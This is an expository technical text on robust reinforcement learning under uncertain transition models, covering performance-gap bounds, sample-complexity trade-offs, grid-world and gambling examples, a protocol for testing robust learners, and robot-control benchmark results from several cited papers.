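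The bound gives the maximum possible protection, and the actual protection depends on what else the agent could do. In three small average-reward models from September 2026, the ordinary policy's worst-case averages were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible were 0, −3/40 and 0.4. The protection is the difference, which was 2, 0.925 and 0.3. In the second model, even the best policy has a negative worst case, so the agent can't guarantee itself zero by abstaining.

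The result assumes that the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, which excludes most problems with permanent failures. It also applies only to a policy that acts well in every state. An agent can reach the best nominal average while acting badly in a state it never revisits under the nominal model, and the adversary can then send it there.

The same reasoning gives a limit for discounted returns. If $D$ is the largest difference between the ordinary policy's nominal values in any two states, then

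$$N(\pi_N) - W(\pi_N) \le \frac{\gamma\,\sigma D}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the three-state problem, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $D$ is 1, and lowering $p$ from 0.8 to 0.3 moves 0.5 of the probability. The limit is 4.5, about twice the actual loss of 2.37, because it treats every transition as uncertain when only every other one is.

Neufeld and Sester's bound on the robust learner's shortfall is often not very informative. In the coin game, where moving the next count by one can change the reward by 2, the bound is about 10.5 times the radius at their discount factor of 0.45. The shortfall cannot exceed 1.82 anyway, because no policy can earn more than $1/0.55$, or 1.82, and abstaining guarantees 0. The bound therefore adds nothing for any radius above about 0.17, and the smallest radius they tested was 0.5.

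### Choosing a learner when data are limited

Yang and colleagues recommend ordinary training when $7\sigma H_0 \le \varepsilon$ and $H_0 < H_\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error per step that the designer accepts in the worst-case average and $H_\sigma$ is the corresponding span for the robust problem. The factor of 7 allows for errors in the estimated model. For the first machine, $7\sigma H_0$ is 0.28, but the ordinary policy can lose at most 0.04, so a designer who knows the nominal model well can use a less strict test.

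Below that tolerance, robust learning can require more data. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\bigl(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The smaller number is enough when $\varepsilon$ is large compared with $\sigma H_0$. Suppose $H_0$ is 10, $H_\sigma$ is 40 and $\sigma$ is 0.02. The factor multiplying $SA/\varepsilon^2$ is then 10 at low accuracy and 42 at high accuracy, so demanding high accuracy makes this factor about four times as large, in addition to increasing $1/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier discounted results for total variation sets showed no such increase, but they were for a radius that is the same everywhere, while Yang and colleagues allow smaller radii in some places.

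Even when the tolerance is high, robust training needs fewer samples than ordinary training if the span $H_\sigma$ is smaller than the span $H_0$. Neither span bounds the other, so the designer can't infer one from the other.

The designer usually knows neither span. In that case, Yang and colleagues train ordinary and robust candidates at several discount factors, cautiously estimate each one's worst-case average, and keep the candidate with the highest estimate. They train the ordinary candidates on one part of the data and score them on another, so a policy can't look good merely because it fits the noise in its training data. This method selects for worst-case performance alone, so a designer who also cares about nominal performance has to compare the candidates' nominal scores separately.

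### Short risky routes and long safe ones

Grid worlds make the trade-off visible because a robust agent often takes a different route. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a 4-by-6 grid resembling a frozen lake. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a target in the second row and fifth column. It earns 1 at the target and loses 1 for hitting a block, which also sends it back to the start. It loses 0.1 for every other move.

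Hitting a block or leaving the grid adds 1 to a separate safety cost, and the expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2. During training every move went as intended, but in the tests a move slipped with probability 0.2. Over three training runs for each method, the ordinary learner settled on the short route past the blocks, and the robust learner settled on the long route around them.

Under this limit, the same route can be acceptable in training and unacceptable in the tests. Without slips, the short route has no safety cost. If it passed three places that each carried a one-in-ten chance of slipping into a block, its expected cost would be roughly 0.3, which is over the limit. A detour of four extra moves would lower the nominal return by about 0.4. By setting the limit beforehand, the designer has decided that safety is worth such a detour, and the learner only has to find the best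 route within the limit.

Ma and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy that satisfies the limit, but with an error that more training does not remove and that grows with the size of the uncertainty set.

The trade-off is clearer in the puddle grid of Klima and colleagues. The more cautious learner took a longer route whose two extra moves reduced its reward by 2, while entering a puddle reduced it by 100. Ignoring discounting, the detour is worthwhile if it avoids a puddle in more than about 2% of runs.

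Taking the safest route can also be a mistake. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses a grid with three windy corridors between the start and the goal. The wind knocks the agent back with probability $\alpha$ in the top corridor, $\alpha^3$ in the middle one and $\alpha^6$ in the bottom one, where $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 0.5. Each step gives a reward of −1.

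Suppose each corridor is five cells long and a gust moves the agent back one cell instead of forward, or leaves it in place if it is at the entrance. At $\alpha = 0$ every corridor takes 5 steps. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the top one takes 30 steps on average, the middle one 6.4 and the bottom one 5.1. A robust agent should accept a detour of up to 23 steps to use the middle corridor instead of the top one, but only one further step to reach the bottom corridor, because the middle one already avoids almost all the danger.

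Zouitine and colleagues solved their grid by repeating two steps. They searched for the model in which the current policy did worst, then trained an ordinary learner in that model and took the minimum of its Q-values and the earlier ones. The method found the worst wind strength after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

### A bet where every gain has an equal price

Panaganti and Kalathil tested their learner on a gambler who bets on coin tosses until the balance reaches 0 or 100. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in the nominal model. When they lowered this probability, the ordinary policy's share of wins dropped sharply, while the robust policy did consistently better.

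A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the gambler starts with 50, the chance of heads may be as low as 0.4, and only winning matters, not how long it takes. If the gambler stakes the same amount every time, the chances of winning are as follows.

| Stake | Wins if the chance of heads is 0.6 | Wins if the chance of heads is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
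| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 50 | 60% | 40% |

The ordinary policy makes many small bets, which reduces the role of luck. This helps the gambler if the coin is favourable and hurts if it is unfavourable. The robust policy stakes everything at once, which lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points with the favourable coin and raises it by the same amount with the unfavourable one. The two smaller departures from the ordinary policy, stakes of 10 and 25, also lose as much with the favourable coin as they gain with the unfavourable one. Robustness is therefore worthwhile here only if the unfavourable coin is at least as likely as the favourable one.

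This robust policy risks the whole balance on one toss, so an evaluator who expects robust agents to take small, careful steps would misjudge it as reckless.

### A test protocol

A designer who can't calculate the scores exactly has to estimate them through tests. Before training, the designer should write down the nominal model, the uncertainty set and the smallest difference in return that would matter. If a bound shows that the whole gap is smaller than that difference, no further comparison is needed.

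The comparison needs at least three agents: an ordinary one, a robust one and a trivial one that always abstains. The trivial agent's score is often known already, so including it takes almost no work. In the coin game, the robust agent trained at radius 2 always abstained, as does the robust policy in Panaganti and Kalathil's two-state example. A table that lists only the ordinary and robust agents can make such a result look like successful learning. If the task has no safe action, the current policy or a simple hand-written rule can replace the trivial agent.

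The two learners should have similar training budgets and equally careful tuning, since an undertrained ordinary agent makes the robust agent's loss of nominal performance look too small. Each agent then needs scores in three kinds of model. Scores in the nominal model measure that loss. Scores in several models inside the uncertainty set, from mild to severe, show where the robust agent begins to outperform the ordinary one. To measure the protection, the tester has to search the set for each agent's worst model separately, because the model that hurts the ordinary agent most may be harmless to the robust one. Scores in models beyond the set show what happens if the designer underestimated the uncertainty. The tester should report these separately because the robust guarantee doesn't cover them. In the coin game, the largest gains came from models beyond the set, and averaging over all the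 coins would have attributed those gains to the guarantee.

Taking the lowest of several noisy scores biases a test just as it biases a learner. If an agent performs equally well in 20 models, its lowest measured average will typically be almost two standard errors too low, so the tester should score the agent again on fresh runs in the model that gave that average.

Detecting a small difference in performance takes many runs. If each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the mean returns differ by 0.01, each agent needs about 80,000 runs before the difference is as large as two standard errors. Using the same random events for both agents usually reduces this number. Repeated runs of one trained agent don't show how much training varies, so the designer should also train each agent several times from different random seeds and report the spread.

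The tester should choose the radius using different models from those used for the final scores. Panaganti and Kalathil show how this search might work on an 8-by-8 frozen lake, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal without falling into the water. They trained agents at radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and tested them in 1,000 games with random actions at rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent trained with a radius of 1.2 reached the goal most often at every rate. A designer who chose that agent would need to test it in further games with other disturbances to measure its performance fairly.

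Their result also shows why the tester should check how a radius is measured. Panaganti and Kalathil define the total variation distance so that it can't exceed 1. Every radius of 1 or more would then describe the same set, which contains every possible transition, so 1.2 and 1.6 would be equivalent. Their program may use a scale twice as large, in which case a radius of 1.2 allows 60% of the probability to move.

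### What carries over to larger tasks

In larger tasks, nobody can list every state or calculate the worst case exactly, and robust training may provide no protection. Zouitine and colleagues compared several methods on simulated robots with uncertain mass and friction, plus a third uncertain quantity in some tasks. They tested 11 combinations of robot and uncertainty set, with 10 training runs each.

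The scores are scaled so that an ordinary learner trained only on the default model gets 0. A score of 1 means beating that learner by the size of the gap between it and M2TD3, an established robust method. The average score covers a grid of models in the set, so it doesn't measure nominal performance.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 0 | 0 |
| RARL, an adversary applies forces to the robot | 0.00 | −1.71 |
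| M3DDPG, another adversarial method | 0.15 | −1.48 |
| Training on random models from the set | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Repeated worst-case search | 1.88 | 3.01 |

On this scale, RARL lost a great deal of average performance and gained no worst-case performance overall. Training on random models, which doesn't aim at the worst case, did better on both measures. A designer therefore can't assume that a method that lowers average performance makes the agent more robust. For the same reason, an agent trained on random models is a useful fourth agent to include in the comparison.

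The average in the last row depends heavily on one robot, the hopper, which accounts for two of the 11 results, with worst-case scores of 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, the average for repeated search is 1.08, barely above M2TD3's. Scores on this scale become very large when M2TD3 improved little on the ordinary learner, so the designer should look at each task separately and at the original returns. On the four-legged "ant" robot, repeated search did worse than M2TD3 with both uncertainty sets, and with one of them its worst case was below the ordinary learner's. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the widest settings, with almost no mass or friction, made the robot's movements too chaotic to learn from.

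The spread between training runs also matters, because an average can show a modest improvement that no single run had. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the worst-case score was 56,700 at the start of the search. It rose to between 68,800 and 74,600 in six of the ten runs. In the other four it stayed at 56,700, because the search found the same worst model again and stopped.

The search can miss the worst model. When Zouitine and colleagues replaced their search algorithm with a plain grid over the uncertain quantities, the overall worst-case score rose from 1.88 to 2.04. A grid is practical for two or three quantities but not for twenty, so when there are many quantities, the measured worst-case score is only an upper limit on the true one. The sets in these tasks also aren't rectangular, so the guarantees for small rectangular problems don't apply.

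Explicit limits on damage remain useful at this scale. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner to move fast while limiting its energy use. The standard robust method had the highest return but exceeded the energy limit, while theirs had the highest return among the methods that respected it. In another task, a car had to climb a hill without going too fast. Both the ordinary and the robust agent kept to the speed limit under normal gravity, but when gravity was 20% stronger, the robust one broke it much less. Ma and colleagues chose the radius for this task by hand from five values. Larger values tended to make the robust agent too conservative, and smaller ones left it behaving much like the ordinary agent.
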